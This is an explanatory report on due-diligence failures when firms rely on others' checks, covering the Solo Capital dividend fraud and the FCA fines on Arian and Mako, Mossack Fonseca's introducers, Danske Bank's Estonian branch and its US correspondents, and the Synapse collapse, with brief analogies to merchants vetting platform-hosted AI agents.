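The four firms were Solo Capital Partners, West Point Derivatives, Old Park Lane Capital and Telesto Markets. The FCA had authorised West Point in 2005 and Telesto only in August 2014. Between them, the firms introduced the clients to the brokers, released the clients' identity files, acted as their custodians and arranged the vouchers. From February 2015 the orders also went through Brokermesh, an electronic platform that belonged to another of Shah's companies. A broker that wanted to know whether a client was genuine, had money or held shares that existed would normally have asked Solo, so all the answers would have come from people who worked for the same owner.

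Solo was supposed to give the brokers its assurance through an AML certificate, in which one authorised firm confirms to another that it has carried out due diligence on a client and allows the other firm to rely on those checks. The UK financial industry's guidance included a standard form for the certificate. The Money Laundering Regulations 2007, the predecessor of today's rules, required the firm being relied on to consent, and supplying the form implied that consent. One example in the guidance was the arrangement Solo offered, in which the broker that executes a customer's trades relies on the broker that clears them.

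The relying firm stayed liable for any failure in the checks, as under FATF's standard. The guidance also told firms to assess whether reliance was appropriate and not to base the decision on a single factor. It suggested looking at the kind of customer, the product and the sums involved. A broker therefore ignored the instructions that came with the form if it accepted a certificate merely because the FCA had authorised the firm that signed it.

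The certificates Arian received also did not show what kind of business the client did. A certificate could confirm that a passport was real and that a company existed without showing how that company could pay for £60 million of shares.

### Arian's certificates and its consultants

Arian was a small broker that mostly dealt in derivatives for investment banks. Shah approached it in August 2014 through a mutual friend, when the desk that would handle the work was running short of business. The one broker who would execute the trades had never traded ordinary shares.

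Client requests began to arrive on 29 January 2015. Each client sent an email asking to be taken on for brokerage services and authorising a Solo firm to release "any KYC you require". The emails were identical except for the name of the Solo firm. The FCA found no sign that Arian asked why 166 supposedly independent clients had written the same message.

Over the next two months, Arian received certificates for all 166 clients and files for 164 of them. They included 118 clients in the United States, 24 companies in the Malaysian territory of Labuan, and others in the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands. Of the 164 clients with files, 107 had existed for less than six months when the process began, and three did not exist yet. One file showed that the only beneficiary of a US pension plan was a 19-year-old college student, who was also the only beneficiary of four other plans on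 Arian's list.

Arian checked that names matched and that each file held the right identity documents and proofs of address. It relied on Solo to check where the clients' money came from. Its policies had no procedure for relying on another firm's checks, and it kept no record of why it had decided to do so.

Trading started on 25 February, before Arian had established whether the certificates were sufficient. For some clients, Arian had the file but no certificate. When it chased Solo for the missing ones, it wrote that it was trading "without those checks, so sooner the better really". If Arian was willing to trade without the certificates, they can't have had much influence on which clients it accepted.

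Arian had no compliance officer and paid outside consultants for a set number of hours a month. The consultants told Arian several times that it needed to understand the clients' business, since the clients looked like "'shells' with no funds" and wanted to trade large volumes. Arian replied that this was none of its business and that it would never ask an investment bank why it was making a trade. That comparison fails because Arian knew roughly what its banks did and how much they could afford, but didn't know either of these things about the Solo clients.

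Arian then asked the consultants to contact Solo themselves for whatever information would make them comfortable, which left Solo to answer a doubt about whether its own clients were genuine. After a call with Arian about the trading strategy, the consultants became "more comfortable". The FCA found that they had stopped raising the point, but did not find that Arian had learned anything new about the clients. Arian later told the FCA that it would have stopped taking on Solo clients only if the consultants had told it to. It took their silence as approval, although they regarded the decision as Arian's.

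The consultants were not entirely reliable either. They advised Arian to classify its clients as professional investors because the clients' owners had set them up purely to invest, a test that any shell company would meet.

### A double check of a check that never happened

On 31 March 2015, about five weeks after trading began, Arian hired a second consultancy to review the clients' files because it had noticed the size of the trades and wanted to be "100% compliant". It told the FCA that it did not want to stop trading in the meantime and "cut off a revenue stream".

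With this second review, Arian appeared to have four layers of checking: Solo, its own staff, its regular consultants and the new consultancy. The new consultancy understood that the regular consultants had already reviewed the clients, and that its own job was only to "double check" the files. But Arian had sent the regular consultants only one example file for each type of client and asked what the files should contain. Arian's own staff had then gone through the rest.

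So nobody independent of Solo and Arian had gone through the full set before trading began. Even the extra checks that the law required for higher-risk clients fell to the broker who would execute the trades. That broker had no experience of such checks and expected to earn commission once trading started.

The second consultancy did find problems. Arian emailed Solo on 13 April to ask about the clients' wealth. Shah replied on 22 April, and two days later the consultancy told Arian that Shah's answers were insufficient. Shah repeated them when he met Arian on 28 April. When the consultancy finished its review on 2 June, it again listed the missing information about the clients' funds. But it considered most of the gaps minor enough to fill later, and suggested following up with the clients around October. The last purported purchases before a dividend took place on 7 August, about two months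 ahead of the suggested follow-up.

The consultancy's belief that someone else had already cleared the clients may explain its mild advice, although the FCA does not make that link. A reviewer who thinks colleagues have approved a client will tend to read a gap in the file as untidy record-keeping, while someone doing the first review might read it as a reason to refuse. The consultancy may also have been influenced by Arian already trading.

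The consultancy's other task had similar limits. From 6 May it supervised some monitoring of the trades, but its instructions covered only market abuse, such as manipulating prices. Nobody had monitored the trades before then. The FCA accepts that the consultancy might have noticed and passed on other kinds of suspicious activity, but still found the monitoring inadequate. Nobody could check whether a trade fitted the client's business or funds, because there was no record of what each client did or where its money came from.

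### Mako's files without certificates

Mako's case is close to a test of what happens without certificates. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Mako, the firm approached Solo in November 2013 to find business for a new trading desk, whose staff had dealt with the group before. Completing the paperwork for Solo's clients became "the number one priority".

At first, Mako expected Solo to provide a certificate for each client. By 20 December 2013 it was clear that Solo would not, and that Mako would have to review every file itself while it was making staff redundant. Mako treated Solo's introductory forms as a way of reducing risk, but received them for only 66 of the 242 clients it took on. After June 2014, Solo declined to supply a form if it had already provided the client's documents, apparently because some brokers had been treating the forms as AML certificates.

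A supervised firm had introduced hundreds of clients but was unwilling to certify its checks on most of them, which was a fairly clear warning sign. Solo may have had an innocent reason, since a certificate creates obligations that a firm might not want. But Mako could have asked how thoroughly Solo had checked the clients, and the FCA found no evidence that it asked.

Mako's manual also contained a better procedure than reliance. It required Mako to send unregulated clients a questionnaire about their financial resources and previous trading. Mako sent it to none of the Solo clients and instead accepted documents from Solo that covered neither subject. Mako therefore gained no new source of information by reviewing the files itself.

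Even so, the files contained many warning signs. Of the 242 clients, 165 had sent requests in nearly the same words. One person owned 27 of the clients, and three people were the account contacts for more than 122. At least 166 of the 177 US pension plans were set up shortly before or during Mako's dealings with Solo. An 18-year-old college student was the sole beneficiary of five of them. In 2015, US rules limited contributions by an employee under 50 to $18,000 a year, so even five separate allowances would have come to only $90,000. Mako's 112 active Solo clients purportedly traded £92.2 billion between them, an average of more than £800 million each.

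Mako's money laundering officer noted in the annual report for 2013 that having so many unregulated clients increased the risk. The firm nevertheless gave every Solo client the same "medium" rating and later selected only two of the 242 files for review. Its automated system for spotting suspicious trades covered 94% of its trades, but not those of the Solo clients, because it could not handle trades made off-exchange. Mako accepted this because its own minimum was 80%. Sales and trading staff believed monitoring was the compliance team's job, while the compliance team was waiting for them to report anything odd.

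Solo's guarantee also reassured Mako. Solo approved each trade and promised to settle it, so Mako believed it could not lose money, whoever its clients were. Such a guarantee protects a broker if a customer fails to pay, but it also removes the broker's usual commercial reason to ask whether the customer can pay.

The table compares the two brokers, using figures from the FCA's notices.

| | Arian | Mako |
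|---|---|---|
| Who made the first approach | Shah, in August 2014 | Mako, in November 2013 |
| Solo clients taken on | 166 | 242 |
| Solo clients that traded | 24 | 112 |
| Solo's confirmation of its checks | Certificates for 166 clients, some after trading began | Introductory forms for 66 clients |
| Purported purchases and sales before dividends | £52 billion | £92 billion |
| Average share of each Danish company traded | 21% | 20% |
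| Commission | £546,949, about 16% of revenue | £1.45 million, about 12% of revenue |

### Vouching for its own people

At Arian, two former Solo employees were the real owners of eight of the Malaysian client companies, and Shah had once been a director of two other clients. Arian had the former employees' CVs on file and had consulted CVs when classifying its clients, but it did not notice the connection at the time. The FCA concluded that Solo could not give an independent view of these clients, and that Arian should have checked for itself whether Solo was still paying them.

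Solo was supervised and handed over hundreds of documents, so an introducer can meet FATF's conditions on supervision and documents and still have a stake in the customer it introduces. The UK guidance of the time did not list conflicts of interest among the matters a firm might consider, but it did include anything else the firm knew about the other firm's standing, which was broad enough to cover them.

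The conflict of interest was greater at Mako. On 30 June 2014, Shah's private company Ganymede, a Mako client, sold 3,455,485 shares in a German company to three other Solo clients at €121.65 each. About ten minutes later, it offered to buy them all back at €122.25, and the three accepted. They gained €2,073,291 at Ganymede's expense. One of the three belonged to a current Solo employee and another to someone who had recently held a senior position there. Solo had sent Mako the three clients' files and described the requests as urgent.

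The FCA found that the deal had no apparent economic purpose except to move money from Shah's company to his associates. Mako handled both halves of the deal and did not question it. A file check could have revealed who owned each client, but the purpose of the connection became clear only from the trades.

### What the brokers paid

In August 2022, the FCA initially proposed fining Arian £744,745. Arian admitted the breaches but contested the amount, so the dispute was only about how to calculate the fine.

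FCA fines generally have two parts, one that takes away what the firm gained and one that punishes it. Arian had earned £546,949 from the Solo business and paid Solo £98,304 of it in fees, and the FCA proposed to take the remaining £448,645. To set the punishment, it started with 15% of the same amount and raised the result by a tenth because Arian had ignored years of published warnings, which made £74,025. It considered this too small to deter anyone and multiplied it by four, to £296,100.

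Judge Timothy Herrington changed both parts of the fine on 11 November 2024, in the Upper Tribunal's *Arian Financial LLP v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024). Arian had passed £307,733 of its commission to the self-employed broker who did the trading, under a contract agreed in advance. The tribunal held that this was a direct cost of the business, which reduced Arian's gain to £140,913. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal reduces FCA fine of Arian Financial LLP by over 60%* (2025), the tribunal gave weight to consistency, since the FCA had allowed a similar deduction for Sapien. Taking the full commission would have been an extra punishment.

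The tribunal also halved the multiplier, from four to two. *Upper Tribunal lays down approach to disgorgement in penalty reference*, by QEB Hollis Whiteman, whose barristers represented Arian, explains that the judge considered the ratio of the punishment to the gain. After the commission was deducted, a multiplier of four would have made the punishment more than twice Arian's gain. A multiplier of two made it £148,050, roughly equal to the gain, and brought the total penalty to £288,962.53.

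The deduction is fair to Arian, which did not keep the money. But the broker who received the commission had also run the extra checks on the clients. A firm that pays most of its income from risky clients to the person who vets them will have less to hand back if things go wrong, and a fine on the firm does not recover that person's share.

Mako settled. It handed back £1,137,283, and its punishment of £750,607 fell by 30% in return for the settlement, so it paid £1,662,700.

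Both fines are much smaller than the £888 million that Denmark and Belgium paid out, but the FCA bases fines on the firm's revenue, not on other people's losses. Comparing each fine with what the firm gained is a better measure of deterrence. Arian paid about twice what it had kept, and Mako about one and a half times. At those ratios, a broker that cared only about money would have expected to profit from the Solo business if it thought the chance of a fine was below about 49% in Arian's position, or 68% in Mako's. This calculation leaves out legal costs and lost reputation, which can be serious. Arian had stopped trading by the time of the decision, according to FIN.'s *Tribunal disagrees with FCA on fine amount*.

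### The Danish tax authority's claim

Denmark's tax authority sued Shah, the Solo firms and many others in the English courts to recover about DKK 12.1 billion (£1.4 billion) paid on more than 4,000 refund claims between mid-2012 and mid-2015. The FCA's £846 million figure covers a shorter period.

The authority lost its case, *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025), which the Commercial Court decided on 2 October 2025. Mr Justice Andrew Baker found that none of the refund claims was valid under Danish tax law, and that Shah and some others had been dishonest in various ways. But every legal claim the authority had brought required proof that particular false statements had misled it into paying. The judge concluded that the defendants mostly had not made those statements to the authority, and that none of them had misled it. Its controls were "so flimsy as to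 be almost non-existent".

The judge concluded that the alleged statements had not influenced the authority's decision to pay. According to New Law Journal's *Greed but no fraud in £1.4bn SKAT case* (2025), he regarded its processing of the claims as clerical. He was also explicit that English law does not excuse a fraudster because the victim should have spotted the lie.

The ruling raises a problem for any organisation that collects attestations without using them. A firm that reads a false certificate carelessly and acts on it can still claim it was deceived, but a firm that would have gone ahead whatever the certificate contained has a much weaker case. On the FCA's account, Arian would have had difficulty suing Solo for deceit over the certificates that arrived after it had begun trading.

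The tax authority appealed the ruling in February 2026, and the Court of Appeal will hear the case from 9 to 16 March 2027 (B.T., *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen*, 2026). Denmark has had more success in other cases. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court allowed it to pursue a British brokerage for nearly DKK 500 million (Christensen, *Verdens måske dyreste advokat sikrer Danmark vigtig sejr i udbyttesag*, 2026). A US appeals court has also upheld a finding that four investors and their pension plans owe $476 million for their part in a tax fraud against Denmark (Law360, *Investors Can't Escape Danish Tax Fraud Case, 2nd Circ. Says*).

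On 12 December 2024 a Danish court convicted Shah over 3,399 refund applications that had brought in about DKK 9 billion and sentenced him to 12 years in prison, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026). The court accepted the prosecution's argument that the documents supporting the applications were fictitious. Shah maintains that he used a loophole in the law. His appeal began in November 2026, and his lawyer is relying partly on the London ruling, according to B.T.'s *Sanjay Shahs forsvar har nyt kort på hånden i ankesag* (2026). Judgment should come in spring 2027.

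### What failed

Solo failed as a verifier because it had an interest in the brokers accepting its clients. This holds however Shah's appeal turns out. Even on his own account, he made money from trades that became possible once the brokers accepted the clients, and some of those clients belonged to his own company or to people who had worked for him.

The brokers' judgement also failed, and comparing Arian with Mako suggests that the certificates were not the cause. Arian had a certificate for every client and Mako had a form for about a quarter of them, yet both accepted hundreds of implausible clients and noticed nothing in time. Withholding the certificates did make Mako read the files, but Mako had no plan for handling a file that was complete but made no sense.

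Checking clients one at a time would have missed most of the warning signs, because a request for brokerage services is ordinary and so is a new company with one owner. Sorting the 242 clients by owner, contact and email wording reveals the pattern, and would have taken an afternoon. Merchants that verify AI agents one credential at a time could miss a similar pattern if a single operator registers several hundred agents under different names.

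Two cases cannot show how often relying firms fail in this way. The FCA investigated brokers that took Solo's business, and any that looked at the same clients and refused them would not have been fined, so there would be no record of their good judgement. It is also unclear how much difference it would have made if one broker had been more careful, since Solo had spread its trades over six and could presumably have approached a seventh.

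With better judgement, though, the brokers that did accept the business would have turned it down, even without uncovering the tax scheme or proving that Solo was lying. The law already barred them from taking on a client whose business they did not understand, and Arian's consultants had pointed out early on that Arian did not understand these clients' business.

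## Mossack Fonseca's introducers and Danske Bank's Estonian branch

The London brokers had the Solo clients' files and misjudged them. Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies, often had no file, because the banks and lawyers who brought in the clients kept the evidence. It seldom asked for that evidence until it was too late. The American banks that moved dollars for Danske Bank's Estonian branch also dealt with the customers only through an intermediary, in this case the branch. They asked questions for years, and Danske lied to them.

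### Companies without known owners

Suppose a banker in Geneva asks a firm in the British Virgin Islands to set up a company through which a client can hold a villa. The banker vouches for the client and keeps the passport copy in Geneva. This arrangement is called introduced business. *Mitigating Risks with Introduced Business Relationships*, guidance from the islands' regulator, the BVI Financial Services Commission, limits the term to cases in which the firm relies on the introducer, here the banker, to collect the customer's information. It excludes referrals after which the firm makes its own checks.

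Mossack Fonseca worked this way on a huge scale. It rarely dealt directly with the people who owned its companies, according to *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, an account of the firm's last two years by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). EuroLatam Lex's *Panama Papers*, a repost of a BBC report, explains that the islands' law then let company service providers rely on banks, law firms and other intermediaries overseas to check who the owners were.

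On 9 March 2016, Mossack Fonseca discovered that someone had copied 11.5 million of its documents. Its staff started emailing intermediaries to find out who the clients were. In late March, the firm told ICIJ that its due diligence was often stricter than the rules required. Two months after the discovery, it still could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75% of its 10,500 in Panama, about 28,000 companies in total.

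Some owners quickly sent passports and bills, so at least part of the evidence existed and nobody had collected it. But a year after the leak, Nicole Didi, a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of the companies, wrote that her client had disappeared. According to its internal emails, Mossack Fonseca suggested that a Uruguayan accountant handwrite and backdate a document so that the firm would seem to have known a company's owners from the start. He refused because a handwriting expert would easily have exposed it. These examples come from a handful of emails, and ICIJ does not say how many introducers could not produce a file.

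The firm's lawyer, Guillermina McDonald, told ICIJ's partners that its clients were the lawyers, bankers and accountants, not the people behind them, and that it always knew what it had to know about the owners. By that definition, the firm could know its customers without being able to name the owners. But when the Seychelles regulator asked who owned the firm's companies there, one of its directors wrote to colleagues that relying on certain third parties was a "gray area" and might break the islands' law.

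On 11 November 2016, seven months after journalists published the first stories from the Panama Papers leak, the British Virgin Islands regulator fined Mossack Fonseca's local company $440,000 for eight breaches. The BVI Financial Services Commission's *Enforcement Action* (2016) lists them. One was a failure to make sure that identity checks took place when a third party introduced a client in writing. Others concerned missing risk assessments, out-of-date checks and poor records. ICIJ's *BVI Hits Mossack Fonseca With Largest Fine Ever After Panama Papers Investigation* (2016) reports that the investigation took six months and included on-site inspections, and that the regulator appointed an officer to monitor the firm.

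The Government of the British Virgin Islands (2016) called the fine the largest the regulator had ever issued. It comes to about $22 for each of the roughly 20,000 local companies whose owners the firm could not name. The leak cost the firm far more, since clients left and some banks refused to process payments to it. The firm closed in 2018.

### Testing the introducers

The British Virgin Islands (BVI) did not ban introduced business. Almost 30% of their trust and company service providers still use it, and some get all their clients that way. But the BVI Financial Services Commission now expects more of the firms that use it.

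The guidance applies FATF's conditions on information and supervision and, like Jersey's rules, bans chains of reliance. The firm should reject an introducer if another country's secrecy laws would stop the islands from meeting their duty to share information with foreign authorities. Senior managers must approve each introducer, and a written agreement must cover access to the records.

The firm must then test the arrangement by requesting customer files at least once every three years, and more often for risky introducers. It must write a report on the results, including the percentage of customers whose files it requested. The introducer should ordinarily deliver the files within 24 hours, while the coming EU rules allow five working days. If the introducer can't deliver on time, the firm has to reconsider the relationship. A firm that ends the relationship must carry out full checks on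 every customer the introducer brought.

Even a small test is good at finding missing files. If an introducer lacks one file in five, a firm that requests ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one missing. The 24-hour limit also leaves the introducer little time to put a file together after the request arrives.

But the guidance sets no minimum sample. A firm that depends on introducers has a reason to keep the sample small, because a bad result could force it to recheck hundreds of customers. Such a test also shows only that a file exists. Mako had files on all its Solo clients and still accepted them.

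### How correspondent banking works

The law firm WilmerHale (2023) notes that Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, has no branch or banking subsidiary in the United States. Danske therefore needed accounts at American banks to make payments in dollars. A bank that processes payments for another bank is called its correspondent, and the bank it serves is the respondent.

Suppose a company with an account at Danske's Estonian branch owes a supplier in Hong Kong $100,000. The branch tells its American correspondent bank to take the money from the branch's account and send it to the supplier's bank. The correspondent sees the payment details, but its customer is Danske, not the company, which it has never met.

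So the correspondent checks Danske, asking what kinds of customers the bank has, how it identifies them and how it monitors their payments. The correspondent also screens the payments that pass through and queries unusual ones. FATF does not require it to run due diligence on Danske's customers. The rules on reliance don't apply either, because the correspondent isn't using Danske's checks to accept the Tallinn company as a customer. In practice, though, it depends almost completely on those checks.

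### The branch in Tallinn

Danske acquired the Estonian business in 2007, when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank. Much of that business served customers outside Estonia, many of them in Russia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true when it pleaded guilty, describes how the branch attracted them by letting them move large sums with little scrutiny. Representatives in Russia and elsewhere could open accounts without sending the paperwork to Tallinn. Some employees created shell companies for customers in exchange for a "consulting fee". The branch also accepted unregulated money businesses as customers, and these made payments for people the branch could not identify.

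These customers produced more than half of the branch's profits over its life. Between 2007 and 2016 the branch moved about $160 billion for them through American banks.

Warnings began almost immediately, in 2007, when Russia's central bank wrote to Danske about payments worth billions of roubles a month for goods that never crossed a border. That year the Estonian regulator also found that the branch's written policies mostly complied with the law but that the branch followed them only "formally". Danske had planned to move the branch onto its central computer system, which would have let its head office in Copenhagen monitor customers directly. It dropped the plan in 2008 because the move would "simply be too expensive".

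In 2012 the Estonian regulator took its concerns to the Danish regulator, which asked Danske about them. Danske's head office asked the branch, whose managers replied with a memo calling the business "prudent and well organized". The head of compliance in Copenhagen passed much of this on to the Danish regulator without checking it. By April 2013, according to one of his emails, the Danish regulator was "very worried" because it had told the American authorities that Danske met its requirements. By then several institutions had offered reassurance about the branch, much of it based on what the branch's own managers had said.

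### What the American banks asked

The Department of Justice calls the American banks U.S. Bank 1, 2 and 3. All three wanted information before opening an account, regular updates on the branch's controls, and answers about particular customers and payments.

U.S. Bank 1 sent staff to Tallinn in September 2008. The branch's employees told them, falsely, that every customer had to attend a meeting in Estonia before opening an account. The employees also admitted that the branch had no automated system for monitoring payments. When U.S. Bank 1 queried a client, they said, the branch would advise the client to split its business among two or three companies so that the American bank's monitoring would not detect it.

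U.S. Bank 1 objected. On a call in November, compliance executives from Copenhagen said it had misunderstood and that the branch would have automated monitoring by the end of 2009. The branch never got the system, and Danske did not tell U.S. Bank 1. The visit had worked fairly well, but U.S. Bank 1 then accepted head office's word over what the branch's staff had said.

Written questions failed again in December 2011, when U.S. Bank 1 asked the branch about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with parties under US sanctions, and for anything it knew about the company's affiliates. The relationship manager named the owner but replied that there was nothing to add, although the owner had three other accounts at the branch. Two months later U.S. Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending it the company's payments. She answered that the company no longer had an account. The company had closed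 the account itself, and its owner kept using the other three.

In August 2013, U.S. Bank 1 and the branch agreed to close the account within 90 days. U.S. Bank 1 let the branch leave voluntarily because it wanted to keep its wider relationship with Danske.

Danske was already looking for a replacement. It told U.S. Bank 3 that it wanted to use fewer payment providers, and did not mention U.S. Bank 1's concerns. When U.S. Bank 3 asked Danske to confirm that the branch met Danish standards, a manager in Copenhagen warned that Danske could not do so. The head of compliance decided that it could, partly on the grounds that U.S. Bank 3's own screening would reject forbidden payments that the branch had let through. Each bank was therefore relying on the other's controls.

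In October 2013, the branch's head of anti-money-laundering filled in the forms. He reported no high-risk customers, although a year earlier he had helped write the memo that acknowledged them. He answered "yes" when asked whether the branch had processes to identify the people on whose behalf it handled money, and he described an automatic monitoring system that did not exist. U.S. Bank 3 opened the account that month.

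U.S. Bank 3 kept asking Danske about its Estonian branch. In July 2014, a Danske compliance executive reassured the U.S. bank's staff, who cancelled a visit to Estonia and planned to review a sample of payments instead. That December, the U.S. bank asked about the branch's latest regulatory examination. A Danske employee drafted a frank reply, but the same executive rewrote it to suggest that the problems were small and already fixed. He left out a damning report that the Estonian regulator had just issued.

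In May 2015, U.S. Bank 3 told Danske to stop sending it payments for shell companies. Danske ignored the request for three months, then sent it more of these payments because U.S. Bank 2 had decided to stop processing the branch's payments.

### The guilty plea

In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud for lying to American banks, and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. The authorities agreed to count about $850 million of payments to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Danish authorities towards that sum, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. Danske was not charged under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering statute. Money Laundering News' *Factual Statement Is a Tale of Whistleblowing* suggests that prosecutors chose fraud because it was doubtful whether that act covered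 Danske and its Estonian business.

The Danish tax authority's claim over the Solo vouchers failed on whether false statements had influenced the victim's decision, but the case against Danske succeeded on that point. Danske admitted that the American banks would not have opened or kept the accounts without the information they requested, so its false answers influenced their decisions. An executive at U.S. Bank 1 told investigators that he would have moved to "pull the plug" had he known that the branch's monitoring was not automated.

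His bank learned in 2008 that the monitoring was manual, but it relied on a promise and kept the account for five more years. Danske was clearly dishonest, but that doesn't show that the American banks did all they could.

### Deutsche Bank's own part

Deutsche Bank also processed dollars for the branch, and two American regulators penalised it for how it did so. From 2007 to 2015 it cleared more than $267 billion in 1,638,844 transactions, including at least $150 billion from Russia and other former Soviet states, according to the New York order quoted in OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks*. The total exceeds the $160 billion in Danske's plea because it covers all the branch's customers, not only non-residents.

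Deutsche Bank correctly gave Danske's Estonian branch its highest risk score, 10, in 2010, but kept the account for another five years. BloombergQuint's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup* (2020) reports that, according to the order, Deutsche Bank feared that dropping the branch might harm its broader relationship with Danske. In September 2014 a senior compliance director recommended closing the account if things got worse, and Deutsche Bank closed it a year later.

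In July 2020 New York's Department of Financial Services fined Deutsche Bank $150 million over its dealings with Danske Bank's Estonian branch, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and another foreign lender, FBME Bank. JPMorgan Chase had dropped all three as clients (Berthelsen, *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase*, 2020). The department's head, Linda Lacewell, faulted Deutsche Bank for failing to monitor customers that it had itself classed as high risk (Axios, *Deutsche Bank pays New York $150 million for dealings with Jeffrey Epstein*, 2020). The penalty was based on the bank's duty to have systems reasonably designed to detect and report suspicious activity (Willkie, *Deutsche Bank settles AML failings with New York state regulators*, 2020).

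In July 2023 the US Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* imposed a separate penalty of $46.2 million on Deutsche Bank for its relationship with Danske Bank's Estonian branch, about $173 for every million dollars cleared. The order cites the high risk ratings, the many reports of suspicious activity and the warnings from senior compliance staff in 2013 and 2014. Deutsche Bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to Willkie (2020), German prosecutors had closed their investigation in October 2020 for lack of evidence that the bank had aided money laundering, though it paid €13.5 million for filing suspicious activity reports late.

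In both American penalties, the regulators objected to what Deutsche Bank did with its own knowledge, regardless of whether it had believed Danske's answers. A correspondent in this position has an incentive not to act against one bad branch, because its customer is the whole foreign bank and it could lose the business of the good branches too.

### Could the correspondents have checked more?

The correspondents' defence is that nobody can vet every customer's customer. Deutsche Bank handled about 800 payments each working day for this one branch. Suppose a respondent has 10,000 foreign customers and a proper check costs $200 per customer. Each of its correspondents would have to spend $2 million and ask for passports from people with whom it has no contract. Many correspondents would probably stop serving small banks in risky countries instead, and honest customers there would lose access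 to dollars.

This is a good argument against checking everyone, but not against checking a few. In December 2013, a senior employee in Tallinn reported internally that some customers were using shell companies and false documents. Danske sent in auditors from outside the branch early in 2014, and within days they confirmed that some customers were shell companies with false or insufficient information on file. After seeing only a few files, one auditor described a "fire raging".

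The American banks had no right to inspect those files, but they could have made access to a sample a condition of opening a dollar account, which the branch needed to serve its most profitable customers. Privacy law might have been an obstacle. The branch would also have offered its tidiest files if allowed to choose, but a bank could have avoided that by picking the names itself from payments it had already processed.

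Mossack Fonseca could have found the gaps in its records by asking its introducers for the documents. FATF's condition that documents be available on request demands nothing of an introducer until a request comes, and for thousands of companies it seems that none had come in time. The American banks did ask Danske's Estonian branch for information, but mostly for descriptions of its controls, and they could not tell from a questionnaire whether a "yes" was true. When an employee of U.S. Bank 1 learned that the branch had kept serving owners it had supposedly dropped, she began requiring written confirmation that it had dropped the owner as well as the company. This was a sensible change, but it still relied on the branch's word.

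### Platforms that vouch for their agents

A platform that hosts AI agents for thousands of businesses and vouches for all of them is in a similar position to Danske, because those businesses are its paying customers. A merchant that admits the platform's agents cannot vet each business, so it will probably ask how the platform checks them. The answer may be well written even if the checks are poor.

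The merchant would learn more by choosing ten agents that have already visited its site and asking for the records on each: who runs it, how the platform confirmed this, and what happened after any complaint. If the platform says it has removed a bad operator, the merchant should ask whether the same people are running other agents under different names. It should also decide in advance how many bad agents it will tolerate before it blocks the whole platform, because by the time it reaches that limit, many of its good customers may be using the platform too.

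## Synapse and its partner banks

Four American banks trusted a software company, Synapse Financial Technologies, to know how much of the money in their accounts belonged to each customer, much as other American banks had trusted a foreign branch in the Danske case to know who its customers were. When Synapse collapsed in the spring of 2024, its records showed customer balances totaling tens of millions of dollars more than the banks held, and the bankruptcy trustee never established why.

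### From the saver to the bank

Yotta, an app that let people win cash prizes on their savings, had no banking licence, so it needed a bank to hold its users' money. About 100 financial technology ("fintech") companies, including Yotta, reached their banks through Synapse, which passed on users' instructions and kept the records.

A bank normally keeps a separate record of what it owes each depositor. Synapse's partner banks held much of the savers' money in pooled accounts in the name of Synapse or its subsidiary, Synapse Brokerage. The banks could see the total in each pool, but they needed Synapse's ledger to know each saver's share.

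Synapse started working with Evolve Bank & Trust, an Arkansas bank, in 2017. In 2023 it began offering apps a programme that spread savers' money across several banks, which it marketed as a way to get more federal deposit insurance. From then on, Ana's money could pass through three banks in a week. Her wages arrived at Evolve, and Synapse moved them through Synapse Brokerage to AMG National Trust Bank. When she paid her rent, Lineage Bank sent the money on Synapse's instructions. Synapse then had to move money between the banks to cover the payment.

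The table shows who did what, based on the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's lawsuit against Synapse, *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (CFPB, 2025), and the bankruptcy trustee's first report, *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee’s Initial Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024).

| Party | Duty | Records it had |
|---|---|---|
| Saver | None | The balance in the app |
| App | Deal with savers and pass on their instructions | Its own users' balances and payments |
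| Synapse | Direct transfers, track each saver's money across the banks, give the banks data | The only ledger covering every bank |
| Synapse Brokerage | Act as custodian for savers in the 2023 programme | The same database as Synapse |
| Evolve | Hold deposits for apps outside the programme, sponsor debit cards, receive transfers | Its own cash, plus daily reports from Synapse |
| AMG | Hold pooled deposits | Its own cash, with no official relationship with apps or savers |
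| Lineage | Send transfers on Synapse's instructions | Its own cash and the payments it sent |
| American Bank | Issue debit cards for five apps and hold some deposits | Its own cash and card payments by customer |

Savers dealt with an app, not a bank, so the banks also relied on the apps or Synapse to check customers. This resembles the outsourcing that AML rules allow, in which the bank is responsible for its provider's work. Until at least the summer of 2023, Synapse gave new savers their account agreement on Evolve's behalf.

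### How the accounts froze

According to the CFPB, both Evolve and Synapse knew by September 2023 that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. Each has publicly blamed the other. Synapse's audit committee hired the investigations firm Kroll that year to reconcile the ledgers, but the dispute continued. In October, Synapse began moving savers from Evolve into its new programme, and about $650 million left Evolve over several months.

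Moving money out of a pool that is already short can leave the remaining savers much worse off. Suppose a pool owes savers $100 million but holds $90 million. If savers owed $60 million leave with their full balances, $30 million remains for savers owed $40 million, and the shortfall grows from 10% to 25% of what is owed. McWilliams could not tell whether transfers between the banks had shifted the shortfall in this way.

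Lineage also told her that in the autumn of 2023 it found that Synapse had put about $60 million of savers' money into a reserve account that secured Synapse's own obligations to Lineage. Lineage moved the money into an account for the savers' benefit and ended its contract with Synapse in March 2024.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and planned to sell its business for $9.7 million. The buyer insisted that Synapse and Evolve first settle their dispute and make sure the accounts at Evolve were fully funded. They failed to do so, and by 9 May the buyer was no longer willing to go ahead.

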